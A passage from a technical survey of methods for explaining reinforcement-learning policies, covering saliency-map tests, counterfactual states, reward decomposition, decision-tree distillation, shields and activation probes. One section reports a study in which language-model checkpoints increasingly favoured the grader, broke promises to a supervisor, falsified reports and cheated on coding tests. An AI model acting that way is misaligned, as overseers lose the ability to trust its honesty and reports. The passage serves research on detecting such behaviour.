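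To measure this behaviour, Rachum and colleagues picked six situations in which steering left, steering right or speeding up had led to a crash two steps later. They averaged the probability that the policy takes the action that led to the crash, and plotted this average over training. They suggest replacing the return with such a measure in a Shapley calculation, which would show how much each input contributes to crashing. They did not do this, so *BXRL* offers a way to specify which behaviour to explain, but no evidence yet about the explanations.

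The choice of observations also affects the result. A measure of overtaking that uses only situations where the car ahead is 20 metres away will be misleadingly low for a policy that overtakes at 10 metres. A policy may also behave arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, and including those situations would change the measure even though that behaviour has no effect on traffic.

### Turning a map into a testable prediction

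In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about what an agent was doing, making 46 claims in total. Researchers used the map to explain the agent's behaviour in 40 of these, but only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

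Atrey and colleagues recommend putting claims based on saliency maps into a standard form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The next step is to change the game and check whether the prediction holds. They used versions of Atari games that let them move the objects and then draw a normal frame, whereas a blur changes only the picture and produces frames that the game could never generate. They tried to leave the concept in question intact, because moving too many things at once would make the result hard to interpret. They tested three claims, each with three kinds of saliency map.

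The best-known claim was that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, which are gaps through the wall of bricks that let the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly. The maps highlighted these gaps. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels in general, the highlight should follow a tunnel wherever it moves. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight faded as the tunnel moved left and grew stronger as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The general claim failed because the response depended on the tunnel's position. Counting how often the agent hit the ball through the relocated tunnel would have been a more direct test.

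In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then earned less, by an amount that depended on the change, so it did rely on the score somehow. But the score remained about as salient as before in every version. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they could not distinguish the changes that hurt performance a lot from those that hurt it little.

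The researchers also had the impression that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. In an ordinary episode, distance and saliency were weakly correlated in the blur maps (−0.19 to −0.32) and even less so in the other two kinds of map. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no consistent effect on any of the maps, so the claim about them failed. The agent might still have been avoiding nearby enemies, since this test measured saliency and not the agent's moves.

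Maps can be a good starting point for experiments. Annasamy and Sycara's maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions. To test this, they placed an extra pellet right beside a route from training, and the agent went past without eating it. Their claim is one of the three in Atrey and colleagues' review that had further evidence.

A saliency map can show that a specific change to one part of the input altered the network's output in a given state. That was enough to identify the fault with the hint pixels, but, as in the Pong case, the map cannot show what rule connects the input to the action. Because the blur formula squares the changes, the map also doesn't show whether a cue makes an action more or less likely. Marginal Shapley values keep the sign, but they assign the cues the same credits for a robot that needs either cue as for one that needs both. At a garden gate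 with a mailbox and no door, the first robot would drop the parcel and the second would keep it, so an auditor has to test them there, or in simulation, to tell them apart.

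## Why this action and not another: altered states and separate reward terms

Someone who finds a parcel at the garden gate will probably ask why the robot left it there instead of carrying it to the door. This question is contrastive because it compares the action with an alternative. One way to answer it is to change the situation until the policy picks the alternative. For example, the robot would have continued to the door if there had been no mailbox at the gate. Another way is to compare the expected reward of each action in the original situation.

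### Drawing a state in which the agent acts differently

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) look for a counterfactual state, a version of the current state s, changed as little as possible, in which the policy takes a chosen alternative action a′. In one example from the Atari game Space Invaders, removing a single enemy changes the agent's move from "left and shoot" to "right". An existing method that edits pixels directly either left the frames unchanged or covered them in "snow", so the researchers trained networks to generate whole frames.

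The agent's network turns a frame into 256 numbers, z, and turns z into action probabilities. Olson and colleagues add an encoder, which compresses the frame into 16 numbers, E(s), and a generator, which redraws the frame from E(s) and the action probabilities. Without a further constraint, the generator would not use the probabilities, because E(s) could contain everything required to redraw the frame. A third network therefore learns to predict the probabilities from E(s), and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. E(s) is then supposed to hold only what doesn't affect the action, so the generator has to use the probabilities to draw the rest.

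To alter a frame, the method looks for a point near z where a′ is likely. Many such points correspond to no real frame, so another pair of networks first maps z to a better-behaved space, where the frame has the position w₀. The method then searches for the position w that minimizes

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | w)).

The first term keeps the change small, and the second decreases as a′ becomes more probable. The generator produces the new frame from the original E(s) and the action probabilities at w.

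### The agent that could not see its own ship

To test whether such pictures can expose a fault, Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. It needed 160 million game steps instead of 50 million, but it scored about as well as a normal agent, and people could not tell the two apart by watching them.

The study's 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one was malfunctioning and what it could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then looked at 20 frames, 10 from each agent, each next to an altered frame and a picture that highlighted the differences. For every frame, they noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Their notes were totaled in a chart, and they answered the original questions again.

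Half of the participants saw generated frames. The other half saw real ones, chosen by searching 25 million recorded frames for the nearest one in which the agent had acted differently.

| | Generated frames | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent, before | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the flawed agent, after | 90% | 47% |
| Named the hidden object, before | 0% | 0% |
| Named the hidden object, after | 60% | 17% |

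Someone guessing both answers would be right 12.5% of the time, so the real frames barely helped. The fall from 63% to 47% could be chance, but participants complained that they were confused. Even the nearest real frame often differed in many ways, such as having far more enemies, and sometimes the ship had moved too. In the generated frames for the flawed agent, the ship never moved.

This is better evidence than the hint-pixel survey because it has a comparison group that went through the same steps and saw the same kind of chart. But the researchers chose a setting for the flawed agent that made the changes in its pictures more obvious, which may have made the motionless ship stand out.

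In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) later fed altered frames back to the same two agents. Frames from the method of Olson and colleagues produced the intended action only 18% of the time for the normal agent and 17% for the flawed one. This makes the earlier result more puzzling, because participants had found the right fault using frames that mostly failed to change the agents' actions as intended. Huber and colleagues suggest that the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, and that noticing what never changes is enough to spot a blind agent. Some of the failures may also come from the test, because the agents take four consecutive frames as input but the method generates only one. Huber and colleagues therefore gave the agents four copies of that frame, in which nothing moves.

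### A more direct method

GANterfactual-RL treats the problem as translation between groups of images, like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. Each group contains the frames in which the agent takes a particular action. A generator alters a frame to match a target action, and a second network is trained to assess whether the result looks real and which action it belongs to. The generator must also turn the altered frame back into the original, which discourages needless changes. This method needs only recorded frames and actions, whereas the earlier one needs access to the agent's network.

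The newer method's frames produced the intended action in 70% of cases for the normal Space Invaders agent and 53% for the flawed one. For three Pac-Man agents, the success rates were 46% to 59%, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method. Leaving duplicate frames and an uneven mix of actions in the data lowered one agent's success rate from 59% to 45%.

The three Pac-Man agents were trained on different rewards, so one chased blue ghosts, one went for power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants were asked which object mattered most to each agent. They averaged 0.8 out of 3 points without altered frames, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. But the altered frames didn't help them choose which agent would score highest or survive longest. That choice also requires knowing which strategies work in Pac-Man, and people often wrongly assume that the agent that survives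 longest will score the most.

### How realistic should an altered state be?

Some participants in the Pac-Man study complained about visual artefacts. The older method also makes mistakes. In one frame from the game Seaquest, it showed the player's submarine twice, which never happens in the game. An agent's response to such a frame may be unrelated to how it normally plays. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) warns that a person who acts on an unrealistic suggestion wastes effort and loses trust in the system.

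A realistic picture can also mislead. *RACCER* (2023) points out that two states can have similar features but be far apart in the actions needed to move between them. For example, a robot sees much the same street from either side of a locked fence. RACCER therefore searches through sequences of actions for states that the agent could reach in a few steps and with high certainty. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) instead generates an earlier state in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. In its study, this helped people identify what in the environment had caused a failure.

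Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared both approaches on a simulated bike-sharing scheme, where a policy moves bikes between five stations. They checked whether the altered states obeyed three rules, including that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. The states from GANterfactual-RL, adapted to work with numbers instead of images, obeyed the rules 82% of the time, and those from three versions of RACCER always did. But RACCER took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, while GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond after many hours of training.

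Realism can be a drawback for finding shortcuts, though. RACCER favours states that the policy is likely to reach, and in the delivery robot's training streets, every such state with a front door also has a blue mailbox. The search might report that the robot would have kept the parcel if both had been missing, which is true whether the robot looks for doors or for mailboxes. A generator trained on the same streets would probably remove both as well. Conditional Shapley values fail to distinguish the two cases for the same reason. The auditor needs a state that is possible but that training hardly ever produced.

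### Breaking the correlation on purpose

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, look for exactly such states. Like the altered Atari games, their algorithm tests a policy where a cue no longer holds, but it also trains policies that cannot see the cue, to check whether the altered task is still possible. It works as follows:

1. Find the critical states, which are those with a higher estimated value V(s) than any state the agent can move to next. These are usually moments just before a large reward.
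2. Train one network to act with different sets of features. In each episode, it sees a random set and the rest are hidden, so it learns a separate policy for each set.
3. In each critical state, set one feature at a time to a new value, and keep the result only if it is unusual. Novelty is 1/√n for a state that the policy has visited n times, and 1 for one it has never visited. The threshold of 0.9 in the experiments therefore keeps states visited at most once.
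4. Run the original policy and the restricted ones from there for a few steps. If the original does badly and a restricted policy does much better, flag the state.

A change may simply make the task harder, an objection that also came up with the Atari games. The comparison in the last step addresses this. If someone moves the goal out of reach, every policy fails and the algorithm flags nothing. If a policy that never saw the suspect feature succeeds where the tested policy fails, the task was possible and the feature probably caused the failure.

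One test used a taxi in a 5 × 5 grid. The researchers added a description of the passenger that normally predicted the destination, and trained a policy to rely on it by scrambling the destination. ReCCoVER examined 16 critical states, with about nine alterations each, and flagged the four drop-offs, one at each possible destination. It flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In the second test, a car had learned to copy the vehicle in front and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged the case where the light is red and the vehicle in front drives on. The car can't ignore that vehicle everywhere, because it has to avoid hitting it, so the researchers hid the vehicle's action only at red lights. After retraining, ReCCoVER flagged nothing in either task.

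An expert still has to check the critical states, set the threshold for "much better", and work out from the flagged cases where in the environment the policy should use other features. The expert also has to choose which sets of features to try. The taxi's five features make 32 possible sets, and the researchers used four of them, including the one that hid the passenger description. The 38 features in the bike-sharing scheme would make about 275 billion sets. In both tests the researchers knew which sets to include because they had planted the fault.

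The definition of a critical state is a more basic weakness. Gajcin and Dusparic give a near-collision as an example of a moment when a wrong action is especially dangerous. But a car about to crash is in a low-value state, often one move away from a better one, so the search for local maxima of state value would tend to miss it. The algorithm also compares policies by their return, which means it depends on a correct reward. If the agent is rewarded for leaving parcels at the gate, a policy that carries them to the door will not score better.

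### Splitting the value into terms

When the reward is the suspect, it helps to see which part of it favours an action. Many rewards are already sums of terms, such as progress, comfort and safety. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train a separate value estimate for each term c, so that

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. To explain why it prefers a₁ to a₂, the method takes the difference for each term,

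Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂),

and shows the differences as bars.

Suppose a self-driving car sees a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes gently, although a passenger thinks it should have braked hard. The reward subtracts 100 for a collision, and the car's estimates are:

| Term | Brake gently | Brake hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8.0 | 7.8 | +0.2 |
| Comfort | −0.5 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
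| Collision | −2.0 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.7 | +0.8 |

Such a table becomes hard to read when there are many terms, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also compute the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here comfort alone is enough, since its advantage of 2.5 is greater than the total disadvantage of 1.9, so the policy picks the action that spares passengers a jolt despite its higher risk of hitting someone.

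An engineer can also use these numbers to locate the fault. Ignoring discounting, a collision value of −2.0 means an estimated 2% chance of a crash if the car brakes gently, and −0.1 means 0.1% if it brakes hard. Braking hard would have the higher total value if the collision penalty were more than 2.7/0.019, or about 142. The engineer could raise the penalty or reduce the weight on comfort, then retrain and check what else changes.

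But the fault may lie in the car's estimate of the collision value rather than in the weights. If simulations show that gentle braking here leads to a crash 10% of the time, that value should be −10, and braking hard would already be the better choice under the existing reward. The same check can tell the two delivery robots apart. Both expect the delivery reward at the gate, but only the robot with the ten-metre rule receives it. That robot's reward is therefore wrong, whereas the estimate is wrong for the robot that follows mailboxes.

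The method cannot reveal a harm that the reward has no term for. If the car drives through a puddle and soaks people at a bus stop, no Q_c includes that harm, and the bars look the same as they would if the pavement were empty.

### What the bars have shown, and when they mislead

Juozapaitis and colleagues used the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing task that rewards safe landings, penalizes crashes and fuel use, and includes several shaping terms. The agents landed well, but the bars showed that the shaping terms drove nearly all their decisions. Even close to the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, the agents chose actions based on their speed and distance from the landing pad.

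Potential-based shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so its bar in the comparison should be zero. Large shaping bars mean either that the shaping can change which action is best or that the estimates are wrong.

How the agent learns the terms also matters. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), updates each Q_c as though the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that term alone. In a grid world with gold and treasure, this led an agent to stand beside the treasure and push against a wall until time ran out. Its gold estimate was calculated as if it would go on to fetch the gold, and its treasure estimate as if it would take the treasure. Taking the treasure ended the episode, so waiting appeared to lead to both rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every term using the action with the highest total, and prove that, when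 values are stored in a table, the terms converge to what the best policy will earn.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used HRA for agents that drive on a simulated motorway or play Pac-Man. The bars helped people work out what the agents preferred. They are faithful in the sense that the agent adds up these numbers to choose an action. But as the treasure example shows, they can be a poor forecast of the reward the agent will receive.

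The motorway agents also show that a display can omit a harm that the reward penalises. One agent earned 15 for being in the right-hand lane and lost 3 for a crash, which also ended the episode. Septon and colleagues gave separate bars only to the three positive terms: changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right. A viewer could see that the agent favoured the right-hand lane but not how small the crash penalty was.

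An agent must be designed to produce reward bars, because an ordinary trained network outputs only the total. Reward bars also require a reward that splits into meaningful parts, and a single score from a reward model doesn't split that way.

### Asking a language model whether it follows the grader

For language models, one can instead ask whether a model would have acted differently if it had believed that something else earned the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's beliefs about the grader, the process that scores its outputs, influence what it does. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions.

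The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that describe what the grader rewards. The documents never show a model acting on this information, so there is no behaviour to copy. The researchers did not add a line about the grader to the prompt, as in the experiments that compared prompts with and without a cue, because a model may disbelieve such a line or recognise it as a test.

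Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite.

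A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other authorities were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, though the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, another safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points before the model learned to cheat and 86 afterwards. In the other, it rose from 2 points to 15.

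Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little.

They also tried a choice with more at stake. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

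| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A test in which it was asked to falsify reports gave a similar result.

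This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed would earn reward. However, it comes from a single training run, and these checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. One authority's documents may have been more convincing than another's, which could distort the gap at any one checkpoint but can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

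A small gap would be harder to interpret. The researchers revised their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and models that could state the new facts when asked often failed to recall them during a task. An auditor who finds no gap in an unfamiliar model can't be sure whether the grader has no effect on its behavior or the training failed to instill the belief.

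## Policies written as decision trees and named concepts

Importance scores, altered states and reward bars each describe one aspect of a policy that nobody can read as a whole. The alternative is a policy people can read, usually a decision tree. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests on single inputs, such as whether the ball's height is above 40. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which names an action. Engineers can build a tree that copies a trained network, or they can train the tree itself.

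### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest way to copy a network is to record its states and actions and fit a tree to them. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these can lead it into states that the network never visited and the recordings don't cover. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by letting the tree act while the copying is still going on. The network is the teacher and the tree is the student:

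1. Run the current student and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no student yet, so the teacher acts.
2. For each of these states, look up the action the teacher would take, and add the state and action to the collection.
3. Draw a training set from the whole collection, favouring states where a mistake could be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to this set and go back to step 1.

At the end, the algorithm keeps the tree that did best in testing. The weight of a state in step 3 is

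w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

which is the teacher's expected return minus the expected return if it first takes the worst available action. Suppose the delivery robot's expected return is 10 both on an empty pavement and at a busy kerb. The worst move lowers it to 9.5 on the pavement and to −90 at the kerb. The weights are 0.5 and 100, so VIPER picks a recorded visit to the kerb 200 times as often.

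For Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves) that won every point, as its teacher did. Without VIPER's weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to play that well. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 small copies of trained networks, including trees. Copying worked better when the student acted during training than when it learned only from recordings of the teacher. On simulated robots and Atari games, though, even the best copying method produced policies that performed worse than their teachers on average.

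### What a close match can miss

The usual measure of a copy is its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. But a copy can have high fidelity and earn little reward, as an example from Bastani and colleagues shows. An agent starts in the middle of a row of 199 cells. The best policy, which the teacher follows, is to walk left to the second-to-last cell and step down, for a reward of 300. The last cell on the left is worth nothing, and the last on the right slightly less than 300. A copy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in 99 of the 100 cells it passes through but earns 0, while a copy that always goes right agrees in only one of 100 and earns more than 299.

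Counting the reward lost through each wrong action would favour the second copy. VIPER's weights only approximate this loss, because they are based on the worst available action rather than the one the copy takes. They would not help here, since every cell on the way has an action that ends the episode with no reward.

The same problem affects audits. If a copy has fidelity F, and a share q of all states is of interest to an auditor, the copy may disagree with the network in as many as

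(1 − F) / q

of those states. With a fidelity of 99%, the copy could be wrong in 20% of the states of interest if they make up 5% of the total, and in all of them if they make up 1%.

Even a tree with perfect fidelity can misrepresent a network's reasoning if the states that would expose the difference never occur. In the delivery robot's training streets, a tree that tests for front doors can choose the same action in every state as a network that follows mailboxes.

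Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, found a mismatch of this kind in a simulated power grid. They trained a network with PPO to reroute power when lines were close to overloading, then copied it into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. But it chose the same action as the network in only 78.3% of test states, and it relied on how the grid was currently connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. The importance scores behind this comparison are less reliable when inputs are correlated, as these may well be. Still, an operator who read the tree to find out why the network acts would probably get the wrong answer.

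A copy can also have faults that the original lacks. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, into a tree with 31 nodes. They then used a constraint solver, a program that searches for a case violating a given condition, to check whether the tree could lose. The solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball, a fault the network did not have. The researchers added a test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses, but the proof does not cover the network, which may have other faults.

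A finding about a copy is therefore only a hypothesis about the original until someone tests it there. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did so in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They copied the networks controlling five simulated drones into decision trees with 97.9% fidelity and calculated the trees' collision risk. Under their worst-case theorem, the networks' risk could exceed the trees' by up to the number of steps times the rate of disagreement, or 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the theorem puts no useful limit on the networks' risk.

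They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The drones collided in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. The match was worse for capturing all three targets, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the close match on collisions to the fact that only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when another drone was within two cells. Those disagreements make up about 0.15% of all states, but if drones were that close in 1% of states, the trees would disagree with the networks in about 15% of those. The 10,000 episodes are therefore much better evidence than the 7% figure.

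### Training the tree itself

A decision tree that controls the agent directly is the policy itself, not an approximation of another one, but it is hard to train. PPO improves a policy through many small adjustments, and a small change to a tree's threshold usually changes no actions, so PPO has no signal for which way to move the threshold.

SYMPOL, a method from Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, solves this with a smooth curve. To test whether an input x is above a threshold τ, it computes

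1 / (1 + e^−(x − τ))

and rounds the result to 0 or 1. If x is 0.5 above the threshold, the curve gives 0.62, which rounds to 1. When PPO calculates its update, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve, here about 0.24, so it can still adjust the threshold. The critic remains an ordinary network, because only the policy has to be readable.

The resulting trees had 50.5 nodes on average. On a pendulum swing-up task, SYMPOL scored −323, compared with −854 for the better of two copied trees and −191 for an ordinary network. SYMPOL's readable trees fell further behind the network in Lunar Lander, where they scored −57 and the network scored 241. Direct training does not always beat copying. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared VIPER, a copying method, with another direct method. VIPER did better with small trees on the pendulum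 task, and the direct method did better at swinging up a pole on a cart.

Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL to find a fault in a policy trained on DistShift, a small grid world where the agent has to get past lava to a goal. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. SYMPOL solved the task consistently, as other methods did. But its decision tree had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which in this layout meant following the wall. It had not learned to go around the lava or to look for the goal.

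The researchers then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Ordinary networks failed in the same way. Retraining with the goal and lava in random positions produced a tree with rules for avoiding walls and lava and for recognising the goal and walking into it. The agent could then solve the random layouts.

DistShift was built to expose this kind of failure, so the researchers knew what to look for. Moving the goal would have revealed the problem without a tree, just as moving the coin did in CoinRun. With the tree, nobody has to guess which object to move. The tree also shows which inputs the policy ignores, since an input that appears in none of the tree's tests cannot affect the action. A blank area on a saliency map doesn't prove that an input has no effect. Moving objects was still useful for showing where the rules led in other layouts, but it wasn't needed to confirm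 that the policy followed those rules.

A copied tree might have revealed the same fault, since copied trees scored slightly higher than SYMPOL on the original DistShift. The researchers would then have had to test the network before attributing the fault to it.

### From objects to relations to actions

Readers can understand a decision tree only if they know what its inputs mean. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, copied Ms. Pac-Man agents into trees whose inputs were 16 numbers that a network had extracted from the screen. On one path, the agent takes action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. A reader can follow these steps but cannot tell from them whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or chasing a pellet.

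Concept-bottleneck agents avoid this by restricting the policy to quantities that people have named. Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut with agents of this type, which work in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as type, position, size and colour. The second uses a fixed set of functions to calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects. The third chooses an action from these numbers alone. Delfosse and colleagues train the third stage as a small network and then copy it into a tree with VIPER. The tree itself plays the game, so its tests are the agent's real rules. In one state of the game Skiing, for example, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

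The relations also keep the trees small. Suppose a ball and a paddle can each be at 100 different heights, and the policy's action depends on whether the ball is higher. A tree that tests one height at a time needs at least 199 leaves to get every case right. If the difference in height is an input, one test and two leaves are enough. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree agents did worse in six of nine games. Agents with a network in the third stage did clearly worse in only one, because a network can calculate distances internally.

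With some guidance from the researchers, including extra rewards in some games, the tree agents did about as well as ordinary deep networks or better on all nine games. They read their lists of objects from the console's memory, so the lists had almost no errors. To simulate a worse detector, the researchers hid objects 5% of the time and added small errors to their positions. Among agents with a network in the third stage, only those playing Kangaroo did noticeably worse.

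The main weakness is that somebody has to choose the concepts. The maze in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, doesn't fit into a list of objects, so the agents lack information that a player needs. When one policy is copied from another, a missing concept can also hide a bias in the original. VIPER's Pong teacher received the whole screen as input, but the tree's inputs described only the ball and the agent's own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues later found that DQN agents, the same kind as this teacher, relied on the opponent's paddle. If the teacher did too, the tree could not have shown it, and the tree's perfect score would have made the teacher appear to rely on the ball.

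Including the suspect concept lets the auditor see it but also lets the agent use it, as the agent did with the opponent's paddle. Naming concepts makes a shortcut easier to find and remove, but does not stop an agent from learning it.

### When the tree is too large to read

Kohler and colleagues distinguish following a policy's steps to one action from reading the whole policy. The Pong tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, but no path has more than 16 tests. Explaining one move is therefore easy, but searching for a hidden rule could mean reading all 385 paths. The drone trees had about 1,800 leaves each, and Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to copy a policy for a simulated running robot. Kohler and colleagues point out that a compact neural network may be easier to read than a very deep tree.

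One response is pruning, which removes branches from a finished tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that pruning can simplify policies without an immediate loss of reward, but that too much pruning lowers reward. A branch that hardly affects the average reward may also handle a rare and dangerous case. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract only the parts of a tree that lead to likely collisions. These parts have 8 to 15 nodes. Extraction works only for harms the auditor already has in mind.

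Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the explanation into layers instead. They apply this to a shield, a separate program that blocks a policy's riskier actions. Engineers compute the shield from a model of the environment and a definition of what counts as unsafe. The risk of an action is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′),

where risk(s′) is the chance of reaching an unsafe state from s′ even if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield normally allows an action only if its risk is below a chosen limit. The result is a table listing the allowed actions for every state, which can have hundreds of thousands of entries.

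The first layer is a tree that sorts states into four categories. A state is safe if every action is within the limit and critical if only some are. It is dangerous if no action is within the limit but nothing has gone wrong yet, and unsafe if something already has. For a critical or dangerous state, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows and why. A third shows what could happen if the agent took a blocked action.

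In one example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle, and the driver wants to know why the car is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that the car has to brake because the distance is below 5 metres. The third shows that after one more step at the same speed, the car would hit the obstacle even if it then braked.

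For a car on a three-lane highway, the shield had 232,216 entries. A single tree for it had 555 nodes, while the first layer had 57 and the second-layer trees averaged 45. A person with one question therefore faces about 100 nodes instead of 555. The two layers saved nothing in one version of an aircraft-taxiing task, where the single tree had 37 nodes and the layers had 33 and 5. Someone checking the whole shield also has to read a second-layer tree for every group of critical or dangerous states. Rieder and colleagues measured readability by the number of nodes and have not yet tested the explanations on people.

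The first tree reproduces the shield's categories exactly, so it avoids the fidelity problem of copied policies. But it explains only the shield, which doesn't constrain how the policy chooses among the allowed actions. For example, a shield that prevents collisions would not stop the delivery robot from leaving parcels at the garden gate.

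## What internal activations and written reasoning reveal

A decision tree built to imitate a network can choose the same actions for different reasons. To find out how the network chooses, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. With many language models, they can also read the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Both sources can mislead, because information about the right cue may be present in the activations or the text without affecting the action.

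### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of the situation from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear. If h is the list of activations at one point in the network, the probe estimates

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

and training adjusts w and b on examples where the researchers know the answer. If the probe does well on new examples, h contains information about the property.

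An activation edit changes h while the network is running and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes, something in h affected it.

Suppose the delivery robot's network contains an activation m, which is 1 when a mailbox is in view, and an activation d, which is 1 when a front door is. The robot releases the parcel whenever

2m + 0 · d > 1.

A probe that reads d can identify front doors correctly every time, even on streets where the doors and mailboxes are in different places. But the network doesn't use d to choose its action. Changing d from 1 to 0 never alters the action, while changing m from 1 to 0 always stops the release. An auditor with only the probe would correctly conclude that the network can recognise front doors, but might wrongly conclude that the robot delivers to them.

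Setting an activation to an extreme value can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. A change in behaviour then shows that the activation can affect the action, but not that it normally does. Researchers can reduce this risk by copying in values from another real input. Removing a direction from h also removes anything else that lies along it, so it is important to compare the result with edits in unrelated directions.

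Researchers regularly use both techniques on language models. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe probes that find information about whether a model's answer is correct. They also describe steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to control how much a model reflects on its work. They report that steering too hard can make a model revert to its original behaviour, so a failed edit is weak evidence that a direction has no effect.

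### Two goals in a maze network

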